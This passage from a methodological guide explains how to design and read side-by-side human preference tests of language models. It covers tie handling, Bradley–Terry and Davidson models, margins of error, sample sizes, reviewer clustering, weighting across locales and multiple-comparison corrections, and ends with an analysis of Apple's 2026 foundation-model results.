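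*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a stronger link between ties and how closely matched the models are in another set of Arena votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 untied votes, but 21.1% for pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the untied votes. The main analysis included only 34 well-sampled pairs, six of them this close, so the 21.1% figure may be based on very few pairs. The paired models also often differed widely in quality, which would make the effect of closeness easier to see.

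A high tie share therefore doesn't prove that a new model is no better than its predecessor, since the prompts may have been easy. The company can check by reporting ties separately for the easy, medium and hard prompts it labelled in advance. It can also split ties into "both good" and "both bad", as Mikhailov and colleagues did, and add a "can't tell" option.

### Bradley–Terry and Davidson

A company with several candidate models usually wants to place them all on one scale. The Bradley–Terry formula does this by giving each model i a worth, πᵢ. The original version doesn't account for ties, so Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win for each model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested two older alternatives that give ties their own probability.

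Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, adds one number, ν, which controls how common ties are:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

If ν is zero, there are no ties and the formula is the same as Bradley and Terry's. Suppose a new model wins 42% of prompts against its predecessor, ties 30% and loses 28%. In Davidson's model, its worth is 1.5 times its predecessor's (w/l), and ν is 0.87 (t/√(wl)). The ratio of wins to losses always equals the ratio of worths, so with only two models, dropping the ties gives the same ratio of worths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces the equality of the two ratios to a principle about choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

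The other alternative, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that a judge calls a tie whenever the difference between two answers is too small to notice. With this method, the new model's worth in the same example is 1.36 times its predecessor's, compared with 1.33 when ties count as half. A company should therefore name its method when it publishes a worth or a rating.

Davidson's formula also predicts that ties become rarer as models grow further apart in strength. With ν at 0.87, two equal models tie on 30% of prompts, but a model with nine times its opponent's worth ties on 21%. This prediction doesn't fit the Arena votes well. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% on ties when they used one value of ν (or its Rao–Kupper equivalent) for every pair of models. Letting the value vary from pair to pair cut the errors about a hundredfold. In both their study and that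 of Tang and colleagues, the overall gap in strength was a poor guide to how often two models tie.

Bradley–Terry models can also account for factors other than quality. *DSArena* adds a term for the position of each answer, so that voters' preference for one side of the screen doesn't affect the ranking. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) counted ties as half-wins and found that frequent ties make rankings slower to settle, although they used automatic scores rather than human votes to decide the comparisons.

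### The margin of error

A different set of prompts of the same kind would have produced a slightly different result. The standard error estimates how large that variation is. To find it for net preference, score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is w − l. The average of the squared scores is w + l, because wins and losses both have a square of 1. The variance is the second figure minus the square of the first, so for n prompts with one result each:

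standard error = √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. In Apple's 2026 comparison, the smaller text model won 45.6% of prompts and lost 23.3%, a net preference of 22.3 points. Apple didn't publish the number of prompts. If it was 1,393, as in 2024, the margin was about ±4.2 points and the plausible range was 18 to 27 points. With 100 prompts, the margin would have been ±15.7 points and the range about 7 to 38. Either range would show that people preferred the new model, but the range from 100 prompts is too wide to tell whether its lead was small or large.

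The margin of error for a win rate that counts each tie as half a win is half the margin for net preference, because the win rate moves by half a point for every point of net preference. A margin of ±2 points on the win rate may therefore look more precise than ±4 on net preference, although the two are equally precise.

It is also a mistake to combine separate errors for the win and loss shares as if the shares were independent. For 1,393 prompts, this gives a margin of ±3.4 points, which is too narrow. A prompt that moves from a loss to a win raises one share and lowers the other, so the gap between them varies more than it would if they were independent.

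For a given lead, ties make net preference more precise. Suppose a new model leads by 10 points on 300 prompts. If it won 55% and lost 45%, the margin of error is ±11.3 points and the lead could be due to chance. If it won 25%, lost 15% and tied the rest, the margin is ±7.1 points and the lead is probably real, although reviewers saw no difference on most prompts.

The formula works well for several hundred prompts but is less reliable for small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare methods for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the results, and describes free software that chooses a suitable alternative. The software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

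A company that uses single-sided ratings should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, then find the standard error of those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this is better than comparing two separate averages because models tend to do well on the same easy questions and badly on the same hard ones, and subtraction removes that shared variation. In Miller's example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, subtraction cuts the variance by a third. A side-by-side test has this benefit automatically because the reviewer sees both answers to the same prompt.

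These margins don't account for bias. If the prompts came mostly from students, adding more student prompts would only give a more precise estimate of what students prefer.

### How many judgements a test needs

Before the test starts, the company should decide what size of difference it needs to detect. It also has to choose the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. A common choice is 80% power, with a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. If the new model would truly win a share p of the untied judgements, the number of untied judgements needed is about:

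n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The table applies this formula to four possible differences. The last column assumes that 30% of prompts end in ties.

| True split without ties | Untied judgements | Prompts, if 30% tie |
|---|---|---|
| 65–35 | 85 | 121 |
| 60–40 | 194 | 277 |
| 55–45 | 783 | 1,120 |
| 52–48 | 4,900 | 7,000 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect a difference. The Danish set described earlier has 600 prompts, of which about 420 would produce an untied result. With one result per prompt, that is enough to reliably detect a 57–43 split, but the chance of detecting a 55–45 split is only about 54%.

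Small tests also exaggerate the differences they find. With 200 prompts and 30% ties, the new model must win about 58% of the untied judgements for the result to be statistically significant. If its true rate is 55%, any test that shows a significant win overstates the lead.

Lee's paper studies how often comparisons need the larger sample sizes in this table. It uses a simpler formula for 90% power, n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the untied win rate from 50%. Among the 34 well-sampled Arena pairs, the typical split was about 82–18, which takes 26 judgements to detect. That figure understates how many judgements a typical pair needs, because pairs with a clear winner were more likely to attract many votes. The six close pairs had a typical split of 57–43 and needed about 500 judgements each.

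Close contests are more common in some fields, such as coding. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the models' programs before voting, neither model won more than 60% of untied votes in 41% of pairs. Those pairs needed a median of about 1,364 judgements. A comparison between a company's model and a minor update to it will probably be similarly close, since the two versions will often behave alike.

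Lee therefore warns against reading an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good. A net preference of 3 points with a margin of error of ±9 is compatible with anything from a 6-point loss to a 12-point gain. The company should say that its test was too small to show which model is better, and state the smallest difference the test could have detected.

Lee suggests using a pilot of 30–100 untied judgements to plan the size of a test. In the paper's worked example, a new model wins 56% of 50 judgements, which implies that the full test needs about 731. But that win rate has a margin of error of about ±14 points. If the true rate is 70%, 66 judgements would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to find. A pilot this small can show that a difference is huge, but it can't usefully estimate a modest one. It is safer to choose the smallest lead that would change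 the company's decision and plan the test to detect it.

Lee also asks whether evaluators could save money by concentrating on the types of prompt that best separate the models. Lee proves that when the difference between models is spread fairly evenly across prompt types, no way of dividing the judgements does much better than matching each type's share of the prompts. When the difference is concentrated in a few types, a short screening round can help. In a replay of existing human votes from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts, screening raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%. For most companies, screening isn't worth the complication, and it would change the mix of prompts used to calculate the headline win rate.

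The paper recommends carefully chosen prompt sets as a better way to reveal differences between models. Preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on the curated MT-Bench set. But the evidence that curated prompts produce larger leads is mixed. The typical split was slightly narrower on MT-Bench (about 79–21) than on Arena (82–18), and the two sets didn't cover all the same pairs of models.

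Lee drops ties throughout, and found that counting each tie as half a win for each model makes the leads look smaller. Counting ties also reduces the standard error, so the company doesn't need many more prompts. For a 55–45 split with 30% ties, planning around net preference gives 1,113 prompts, almost the same as the 1,120 in the table. A company that tests many locales at once also needs to correct for false wins due to chance.

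### Why three ratings are not three observations

These calculations assume one independent result per prompt. If three reviewers judge each of 300 prompts, the company has 900 ratings but fewer than 900 independent observations, because all three reviewers see the same two answers. If the new model happens to write an unusually good birthday message, it will probably win all three ratings, so the second and third add little information.

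The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the ratings of one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than ratings of different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With m ratings per prompt:

effective number of observations = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 300 prompts with three ratings each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 900 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 450. The table shows other ways to divide the same 900 ratings. Its margins of error are for net preference, calculated from Apple's win and loss shares.

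| Prompts | Reviewers per prompt | Effective observations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | ±5.2 points |
| 450 | 2 | 600 | ±6.4 points |
| 300 | 3 | 450 | ±7.4 points |
| 180 | 5 | 300 | ±9.0 points |
| 90 | 10 | 164 | ±12.3 points |

A company that treated the 300-prompt test as 900 independent observations would report a margin of error of ±5.2 points instead of ±7.4. Adding more reviewers to those 300 prompts could never raise the effective number of observations above 300/0.5 = 600.

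The company can estimate the correlation from a pilot. In the previous section's example, Freja and Mikkel's verdicts have a correlation of 0.61 when scored as +1, 0 and −1. With that correlation, three ratings on each of 300 prompts give only as much information as about 405 independent observations. Good agreement between reviewers is reassuring, but it also means that each additional reviewer adds less new information.

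The company can get the margin of error right in two ways. It can take a majority vote on each prompt and use the standard error formula with n as the number of prompts. Or it can average the ratings for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error.

Ignoring the similarity between repeated results can leave a study with less statistical power than planned. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment on AI code editing whose sample size calculation treated every pair of results as independent. The experiment repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. The repeats were so alike that the effective number of observations was 2.4 to 12.4 times smaller than the total, depending on the model and the outcome. The paper acknowledges that its planned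 power no longer applied and that more tasks, rather than more repeats, would have helped.

Translated prompts form clusters too. Miller examined MGSM, a benchmark of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in German will often fail it in French. Allowing for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage. A company that adapts one set of prompts for several locales should expect its overall margin of error to be too small if it treats the versions of a prompt as independent.

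Lee found almost no effect of this kind on Arena, because nearly every vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt. That finding doesn't apply to a fixed prompt set with several reviewers.

Lee also calculated the effect of a slight correlation among all the judgements in a test, which could arise if one training session biased every reviewer the same way. With a correlation of just 0.001, no number of judgements would detect a 55–45 split with 90% power, because more data can't average out an influence that affects every rating.

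### More prompts or more reviewers?

When the number of ratings is fixed, adding prompts usually improves an overall win rate more than adding ratings per prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings based on human ratings of documents were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), in which crowd workers judged explanations of the units inside a neural network, found that one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets.

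In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for a different kind of test. They simulated ratings based on datasets of offensive tweets and toxic comments, then measured how closely models matched the human ratings of each item. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reliable results than collecting fewer ratings on more items. Their test depends on knowing the typical human rating of each item precisely, whereas a side-by-side test needs only the average preference across all prompts, so an imprecise verdict on one prompt matters much less.

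Having several reviewers per prompt still makes sense when the company wants to measure agreement, find reviewers' mistakes or learn how opinion divides on subjective prompts. One compromise is to have three people judge each prompt in a random fifth of the set and one person judge each of the rest. The company would then average the ratings on each prompt so that prompts with three reviewers don't count more than the others.

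Costs matter too, because a new prompt needs someone to write, translate or check it. The number of reviewers per prompt that gives the smallest margin for the money is:

√((cost of a prompt / cost of a judgement) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If a prompt costs £9, a judgement costs £2.25 and the correlation between judgements of the same prompt is 0.5, the best number of judgements per prompt is two. If a prompt costs £36, it is four. When the prompts already exist, the company should have each one judged once before it pays for second judgements.

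The company can also generate a new pair of answers for each reviewer. Models usually produce a different answer each time, so the ratings then depend less on one unusually good or bad answer. In Miller's equivalent example for automatic tests, where every level of difficulty is equally common, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. In a human test, however, reviewers no longer judge the same pair, so the company can't use those ratings to measure how much they agree.

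*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. This makes a study easier to repeat, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce noise, because it can change a model's average score and even increase the variation between questions. A company that wants to know what users will prefer should test the models at the settings those users will get.

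The number of different reviewers also matters, even with one rating per prompt. If three people judge all 600 Danish prompts, the result depends heavily on their tastes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tests needed larger budgets once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. For one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly found that below a certain number of model judges, no number of items could make the results reliable enough.

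For the Danish test, each of the 30 reviewers could judge 20 of the 600 prompts, assigned at random within each category. To calculate a margin of error that covers variation among both prompts and reviewers, the company can repeatedly draw random samples of both, with replacement, and measure how much the net preference changes.

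## Comparing and combining results from different locales

Suppose the company repeats its Danish test in seven other languages. The new model has a net preference of +25 points in seven of the eight languages and −15 in the eighth. The equal-weight average is still +20. If the company publishes only that figure, users in the eighth locale will read that the new model is a clear improvement, even though their own reviewers preferred the old one.

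### How far locales can differ

Gaps this large occur in practice. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B in 23 languages, again with GPT-4o as the judge, Aya's average net preference was +49 points. It was +93 in Hebrew and −21 in English.

A single training step can also help most languages and harm one. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested small models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. On a question-answering test in nine languages, two of the four assistants improved in most languages, but all four got worse in Bengali. Tülu 2, one of the two that mostly improved, had only 71 Bengali examples among the roughly 1.3 million in its first stage of assistant training.

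A single figure for English can also hide differences between its varieties. In another test, models read transcripts of a word game and guessed the secret word. One model was at first about equally accurate on games between American, Nigerian and Indian speakers. One round of training raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points on the American games, 20.3 on the Nigerian games and 15.2 on the Indian games.

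The broadest evidence from human votes comes from Arena. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, and compared the pooled ranking with separate rankings for language families. The top five models in the pooled ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the family rankings. One of them, Grok-4, came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

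Some of that movement is probably noise. The researchers ranked models for any group with at least 50 votes, and with 52 models that can mean fewer than two votes per model. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to calculate it, which makes rankings from small groups look more accurate than they are. They found that 72% of decisive votes cancel out because another voter chose the opposite model from the same pair. This is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it seems, because the same thing would happen if voters in every language had identical tastes and the better model won 64% of the time.

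### Weighting by prompts, locales or users

Any average across locales gives each locale a weight, and the choice of weights can change which model wins overall. In this invented example, reviewers call a tie on 30% of prompts in every locale.

| Locale | Prompts | Share of users | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 2,000 | 35% | +12 |
| German | 400 | 10% | +8 |
| Danish | 300 | 5% | +6 |
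| Hindi | 300 | 50% | −14 |

If every prompt counts equally, the overall net preference is +8 points, because two-thirds of the prompts are in English. If every locale counts equally, it is +3. If the company weights the locales by their share of users, it is −2, because half the users write in Hindi.

The weights also affect the margin of error. When the locales use separate prompts and reviewers, the formula is:

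margin = 1.96 × √(sum over locales of weight² × standard error²)

This gives ±3.0 points when weighting by prompts, ±4.0 by locale and ±4.9 by users, so only the prompt-weighted average is clearly different from zero. But the Hindi result on its own is −14 ± 9.3, so that decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

Weighting by prompts is the hardest choice to defend unless the company matched the number of prompts to usage, because otherwise the weights only reflect how many prompts it happened to have in each language. Equal weights describe a typical locale, but in this example they make each Danish user count ten times as much as each Hindi user. Weighting by users gives a result for the typical user, though it can hide a poor result in a small locale. If the Danish result fell from +6 to −40, the user-weighted average would drop by only 2.3 points.

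A company that plans to publish a user-weighted figure should divide its prompts among locales in proportion to their users. With 1,500 of the 3,000 prompts in Hindi, the margin would shrink from ±4.9 to about ±3.0 at no extra cost per prompt. But Danish would then have only 150 prompts, too few for a useful separate result, so small locales need a minimum number of prompts.

### Why 60% in Japanese may be no better than 50% in German

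Suppose the new model wins 60% of prompts in Japanese and 50% in German, with ties kept in the total. It may still have improved by the same amount in both. In the table below, the two models' answers differ by the same amounts in both languages, but the German reviewers call a tie whenever the difference is small.

| Difference between the answers | Prompts | Japanese verdict | German verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
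| New model clearly better | 50 | win | win |
| New model slightly better | 10 | win | tie |
| Old model slightly better | 10 | loss | tie |
| Old model clearly better | 30 | loss | loss |

The net preference is +20 in both languages because small wins and small losses are equally common here, so counting them as ties doesn't change it. If the 20 small differences had split 15 to 5 in the new model's favour, the net preference would be +30 in Japanese and still +20 in German.

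Some people readily use the ends of a scale, while others keep to the middle. Survey researchers call such habits response styles. In the 2024 Arena votes that Kreutzer and colleagues examined, the share of ties ranged from 27% to 43% across languages. People who write in different languages also ask different questions, so response style may explain only part of that range. Habits can also differ within a country. Petrova and colleagues found that ties on the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over.

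The result in each locale depends as much on the old model's quality there as on the reviewers' habits. Suppose the share of prompts that get an acceptable answer rises from 50% with the old model to 70% with the new one in Japanese, and from 85% to 90% in German. If reviewers prefer an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one and otherwise call a tie, the net preference for the new model is +20 points in Japanese and +5 in German, even though its German answers are still much better. How much more Japanese improved also depends on the measure. Its net preference is four times as large, but unacceptable answers fell by 40% in Japanese and by a third in German.

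The same behaviour can win in one country and lose in another because local expectations differ. Vij and colleagues report that direct refusals would seem impolite in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. If a new model refuses harmful requests more bluntly than its predecessor, reviewers in Japan may prefer the old model while reviewers elsewhere see no difference. Under a shared rubric that defines good refusals as direct, the more polite answer would score lower. In Cantonese, the models sometimes refused without saying so, by steering the user towards legal alternatives. Reviewers need local examples of such answers, or some will treat them as evasive and others as tactful.

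The models' settings can also affect results more in some languages than in others. In the comparison of Aya and Qwen, Kreutzer and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 for every language, and later realised that a lower value would have suited Qwen better. At zero, Qwen led by 10 points in Japanese, but at 1.0 Aya led by 43. In Persian, Aya's lead grew from 18 points to 81. Part of the difference in results between languages therefore came from the temperature.

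### Putting locales on the same footing

One remedy is to have reviewers in every locale judge some of the same items, known as anchor items. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, used this method at Meta with professional translators in 14 languages. The translators scored machine translations from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the meaning. All of them also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, whose quality earlier evaluators had agreed on. The researchers then corrected each language's scores:

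adjusted score = raw score + (agreed average for the anchor items − local reviewers' average for them)

If the agreed average is 3.0 and the local reviewers average 3.2, they are slightly lenient, and the correction subtracts 0.2 from their other scores.

For translation into English, the raw score was 4.94 for Hindi and 3.70 for Bulgarian. After the correction, the scores were 4.64 and 4.19, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent gap in quality had come from differences in the reviewers' strictness. Hindi fell from first place to third, and Portuguese rose from fifth to second.

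There was no true score to check these results against, but the correction raised the correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality from 0.80 to 0.85 across both translation directions. Meta used the same approach in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), its project to build translation systems for about 200 languages.

In side-by-side tests, a reviewer's leniency mostly cancels out between the two answers, so the company should use anchors to compare tie rates rather than leniency, as in the earlier check on reviewers from two vendors. If German reviewers call more ties than Japanese reviewers on the same English pairs, and the main tests show a similar gap, the reviewers' habits probably explain most of the gap in the main tests.

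English anchors exclude reviewers who don't read English, and, as Licht and colleagues acknowledge, people may judge English differently from their own language. A company can also use pairs that contain the same planted mistake in every language, such as a wrong date in a summary. If Danish reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes and Hindi reviewers catch 60%, accuracy counts for less in the Hindi preference results than in the Danish ones, whatever the rubric requires.

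Matched prompts remove another source of variation. To compare Danish with German, the company should use only the 180 prompts adapted from the shared set and, for each prompt, subtract one language's result from the other's.

If locales have different mixes of prompt categories, the company can calculate the net preference for each category and apply the same category weights in every locale. This works only for categories that every locale has.

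In the Japanese and German example, single-sided ratings would show that Japanese rose from 50% to 70% and German from 85% to 90%, while net preference shows only +20 and +5. Comparing single-sided ratings across locales requires anchor items to correct for differences in rater leniency.

### Ten Indian languages in text and speech

*PARIKSHA* collected both kinds of judgement in ten Indian languages, with about 90,000 human ratings of 30 models. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors don't rise in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states. Three people judged each item on a smartphone and recorded a spoken reason for each comparison. They worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, which few other evaluations reach.

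GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did best in most of the languages. Reviewers agreed slightly more on comparisons than on single-sided ratings (kappa of 0.54 versus 0.49). Most reviewers who gave feedback found comparisons easier, partly because single-sided ratings required them to search the web to check for invented facts. Agreement on comparisons was lower for cultural prompts (0.50) than for other prompts (0.57), so local questions may need more reviewers than general ones.

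The total number of ratings is large, but the study compared each pair of models on only 20 prompts per language. With win and loss shares like those in Apple's 2026 text comparison, the margin of error for one pair in one language would be about ±35 points. The study is therefore better at sorting models into broad tiers than at separating closely ranked ones. The number of models also ranged from 12 in Marathi to 20 in Hindi. Each model's rating depends on its opponents, so a rating in Hindi isn't directly comparable with one in Marathi.

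*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) examines how many reviewers a stable ranking needs. More than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems, using 5,357 sentences in ten Indian languages. In each comparison, the listener first chose an overall winner or said that both were good or both bad. The website locked that choice before asking about six qualities, including intelligibility and expressiveness, so listeners couldn't change it to fit their later ratings.

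The researchers then recalculated the ranking from smaller samples and compared it with the ranking from the full sample. They aimed for a rank correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. About 100 listeners were enough with all seven systems, and about 200 with five. With 200 listeners, it took about 1,000 sentences to reach that correlation for five or seven systems and 500 for three.

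The ranking of the systems stabilized before their scores did. With five systems and 200 listeners, the confidence intervals were still about 17 rating points wide on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means winning only 52.5% of untied comparisons. In the full results, the second- and third-place systems were about five points apart, and even 120,000 comparisons were not enough to show which was better.

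The figure of 100–200 reviewers applies to a ranking pooled across languages, so a company shouldn't assume that it is enough for every locale or divide it among its locales. Spread evenly over ten languages, 200 listeners would be only 20 in each. The systems were also far apart, with overall win rates from 19% to 70%, whereas a new model and its predecessor may be nearly equal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in nine of the ten languages, but the order of the next three systems varied by language.

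The pooled ranking also has a weighting problem. Two of the systems supported all ten languages, but one supported only two, so its overall score covers just those two languages, while the leaders' scores cover eight to ten.

In the study, researchers trained a classifier on some of the languages to predict each listener's overall choice from the six quality ratings. In five languages it hadn't seen, it was right 86% of the time, and at least 83% of the time in each. This suggests that listeners in different languages weigh the qualities in similar ways, which would support using a shared rubric. But all the listeners lived in India and 94% were about 40 or younger, so the finding may not extend to Denmark and Japan.

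### False alarms across 25 languages

A company that tests many languages will find some differences by chance. Suppose it tests 25 languages at the 5% level and the new model is exactly as good as the old one in all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72, or 72%

Half of the false alarms would be apparent wins and half apparent losses. The chance that at least one language shows a significant decline is about 47%. These figures assume the results are independent. If the languages share adapted prompts, false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is somewhat lower.

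The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Kreutzer and colleagues note that WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, already uses it. With 25 languages, each result must have a p-value below 0.2%. For 600 prompts with 30% ties and no real difference between the models, the correction widens the margin of error from ±6.7 points to ±10.6. Detecting the same difference with 80% power then takes about twice as many prompts.

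The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a company flags, instead of the chance of having any. The company ranks its 25 p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by 25, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.1. The company would flag only the first result under Bonferroni but the first three under Benjamini–Hochberg.

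Neither method suits every decision. Before a launch, missing a real decline in Danish may do more harm than investigating a false one. The company could use the ordinary 5% threshold to find possible declines, then repeat the test in those languages with new prompts and reviewers. If there were no real differences, the chance of any of the 25 languages showing a significant decline both times would be under 2%.

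### Borrowing strength from other locales

A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating every locale separately and averaging them all. It assumes that locales differ, but usually by a limited amount, and pulls uncertain results towards the average. Petrova and colleagues used such a model for HUMAINE and estimated from the data how much groups tended to differ.

In its simplest form, the estimate for one locale is:

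estimate = average + k × (local result − average), where k = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results across locales, and SE is the standard error of the local result. When the local result is precise, k is close to 1 and the estimate stays near that result, but as the noise grows, k approaches 0 and the estimate moves toward the average. This would moderate many of the extreme rankings that Moondra and colleagues found for small groups of voters.

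The same calculation can hide a real failure. Suppose 25 locales average +20 points, τ is 7 points and one locale's result is −15. With 30% ties, 100 prompts give that locale a standard error of about 8 points, so the calculation moves its estimate from −15 to +5. With 600 prompts, the estimate is −8.

Pulling a locale's result towards the average makes sense if the result is extreme only because of which prompts were chosen, but not if the new model had almost no training data in that language. Tülu 2 had few Bengali training examples, which was a reason to treat Bengali separately before seeing any results. A company can group locales by how well the model supports them, so that the estimate for a weakly supported language is pulled towards those for similarly supported languages. It should always publish the unadjusted results beside the adjusted estimates, and investigate any locale where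 the two have opposite signs.

### A table for publishing locale results

The template below uses the four invented locales from the weighting example. Every margin is at the 95% level.

| Locale | Prompts | Reviewers | Win | Tie | Loss | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 2,000 | 60 | 41% | 30% | 29% | +12 ± 3.6 |
| German | 400 | 30 | 39% | 30% | 31% | +8 ± 8.2 |
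| Danish | 300 | 30 | 38% | 30% | 32% | +6 ± 9.4 |
| **Hindi (worst locale)** | 300 | 30 | 28% | 30% | 42% | −14 ± 9.3 |
| Average, equal weights | 3,000 | 150 | 36.5% | 30% | 33.5% | +3 ± 4.0 |
| Average, weighted by users | 3,000 | 150 | 34% | 30% | 36% | −2 ± 4.9 |

The company should also report the user weights, each locale's prompt categories and the tie rates on any anchor items. It should say whether the margins are corrected for comparing several locales. With a Bonferroni correction for four locales, the Hindi margin is ±11.9, and the whole interval is still below zero.

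Some locale always comes last, even when the model has improved equally everywhere. With 25 locales of 600 prompts each and 30% ties, the lowest-scoring locale would typically appear about 7 points below its true result by chance alone. A second test in that locale, with new prompts, gives a fairer estimate, and the company should publish both results.

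## Reading a win over a predecessor: Apple's 2026 results

In June 2026 Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM) and reported how people compared them with the 2025 versions. AFM 3 Core runs on the user's device and AFM 3 Cloud runs on Apple's servers. A larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, appeared only in the published speech tests. Apple gave most results as a win share and a loss share, and the other measures in the table are calculated from those.

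| Test | New model | Win | Tie | Loss | Net preference | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AFM 3 Core | 45.6% | 31.1% | 23.3% | +22.3 | 66% | 61% |
| Text | AFM 3 Cloud | 64.7% | 26.6% | 8.7% | +56.0 | 88% | 78% |
| Images | AFM 3 Cloud | 37.8% | 52.6% | 9.6% | +28.2 | 80% | 64% |
| Dictation | AFM 3 Core Advanced | 44.7% | 37.7% | 17.6% | +27.1 | 72% | 64% |
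| Images | AFM 3 Core | – | – | – | – | more than 61% | – |

The tie column is the share left after wins and losses. Apple doesn't name this share in its 2026 text, but it labelled the middle share "Tie" in its 2025 charts, so the 2026 remainder is probably ties too.

AFM 3 Cloud's text result is the best on every measure, but the order of the other three results depends on the measure. By win share, Core's text result is second and Cloud's image result is last. By net preference, those two swap places, because Cloud won on fewer image prompts than Core did on text prompts but also lost on far fewer.

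Apple wrote that "users" preferred the new Core model on image prompts more than 61% of the time when they preferred either model, although it describes its graders as in-house. That figure excludes ties. The comparable figure for text is 66%, because the 45.6% is a share of all text prompts, including ties. If Core tied on images as often as Cloud did, it won about 29% of image prompts and lost about 18%, for a net preference of about 10 points. If it tied only as often as it did on text, the net preference was about 15 points. Image understanding is therefore probably where Core improved least.

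The dictation test instead compared the new system with Apple's previous dictation system. Apple asked people which did better on overall quality and on six narrower dimensions: punctuation, capital letters, layout, capturing the meaning, handling hesitations and false starts, and style. People preferred the new system on all seven, but the table shows only the overall quality figures.

### What Apple disclosed

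| Subject | What Apple's text gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | They were in-house graders | How many there were, where they lived and how often they agreed |
| Rubric | Instruction following, truthfulness and presentation, plus image understanding for images | The scales, and how the ratings led to a win or a tie |
| Prompts | Image prompts were in English | The number of prompts and the mix of categories |
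| Locales | Four groups covering 25 languages | A result for any single language |
| Precision | Shares to one decimal place | Margins of error |
| Models | The new models were still in development | Which versions of the 2025 models they faced |

The missing prompt counts matter less for the main question of whether people preferred the new models than for more detailed results, such as those for a single language. Core's text lead would be distinguishable from zero with roughly 50 prompts, and the other three leads in the table would need even fewer. But if Apple had spread 1,393 prompts evenly over 25 languages, each language would have about 56, and a result of +22 for Core in one language would have a margin of error of about ±21 points.

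Apple charted the text results for four groups: English, a group of eight languages that includes French and Japanese, a group of six that includes Danish and Turkish, and a group of ten that includes Arabic and Thai. It called Cloud's lead "consistent across all locale regions", but a group's average can improve even if quality declined in one of its languages. Apple also doesn't explain in the text whether the headline figures combine all four groups and, if so, how it weighted them.

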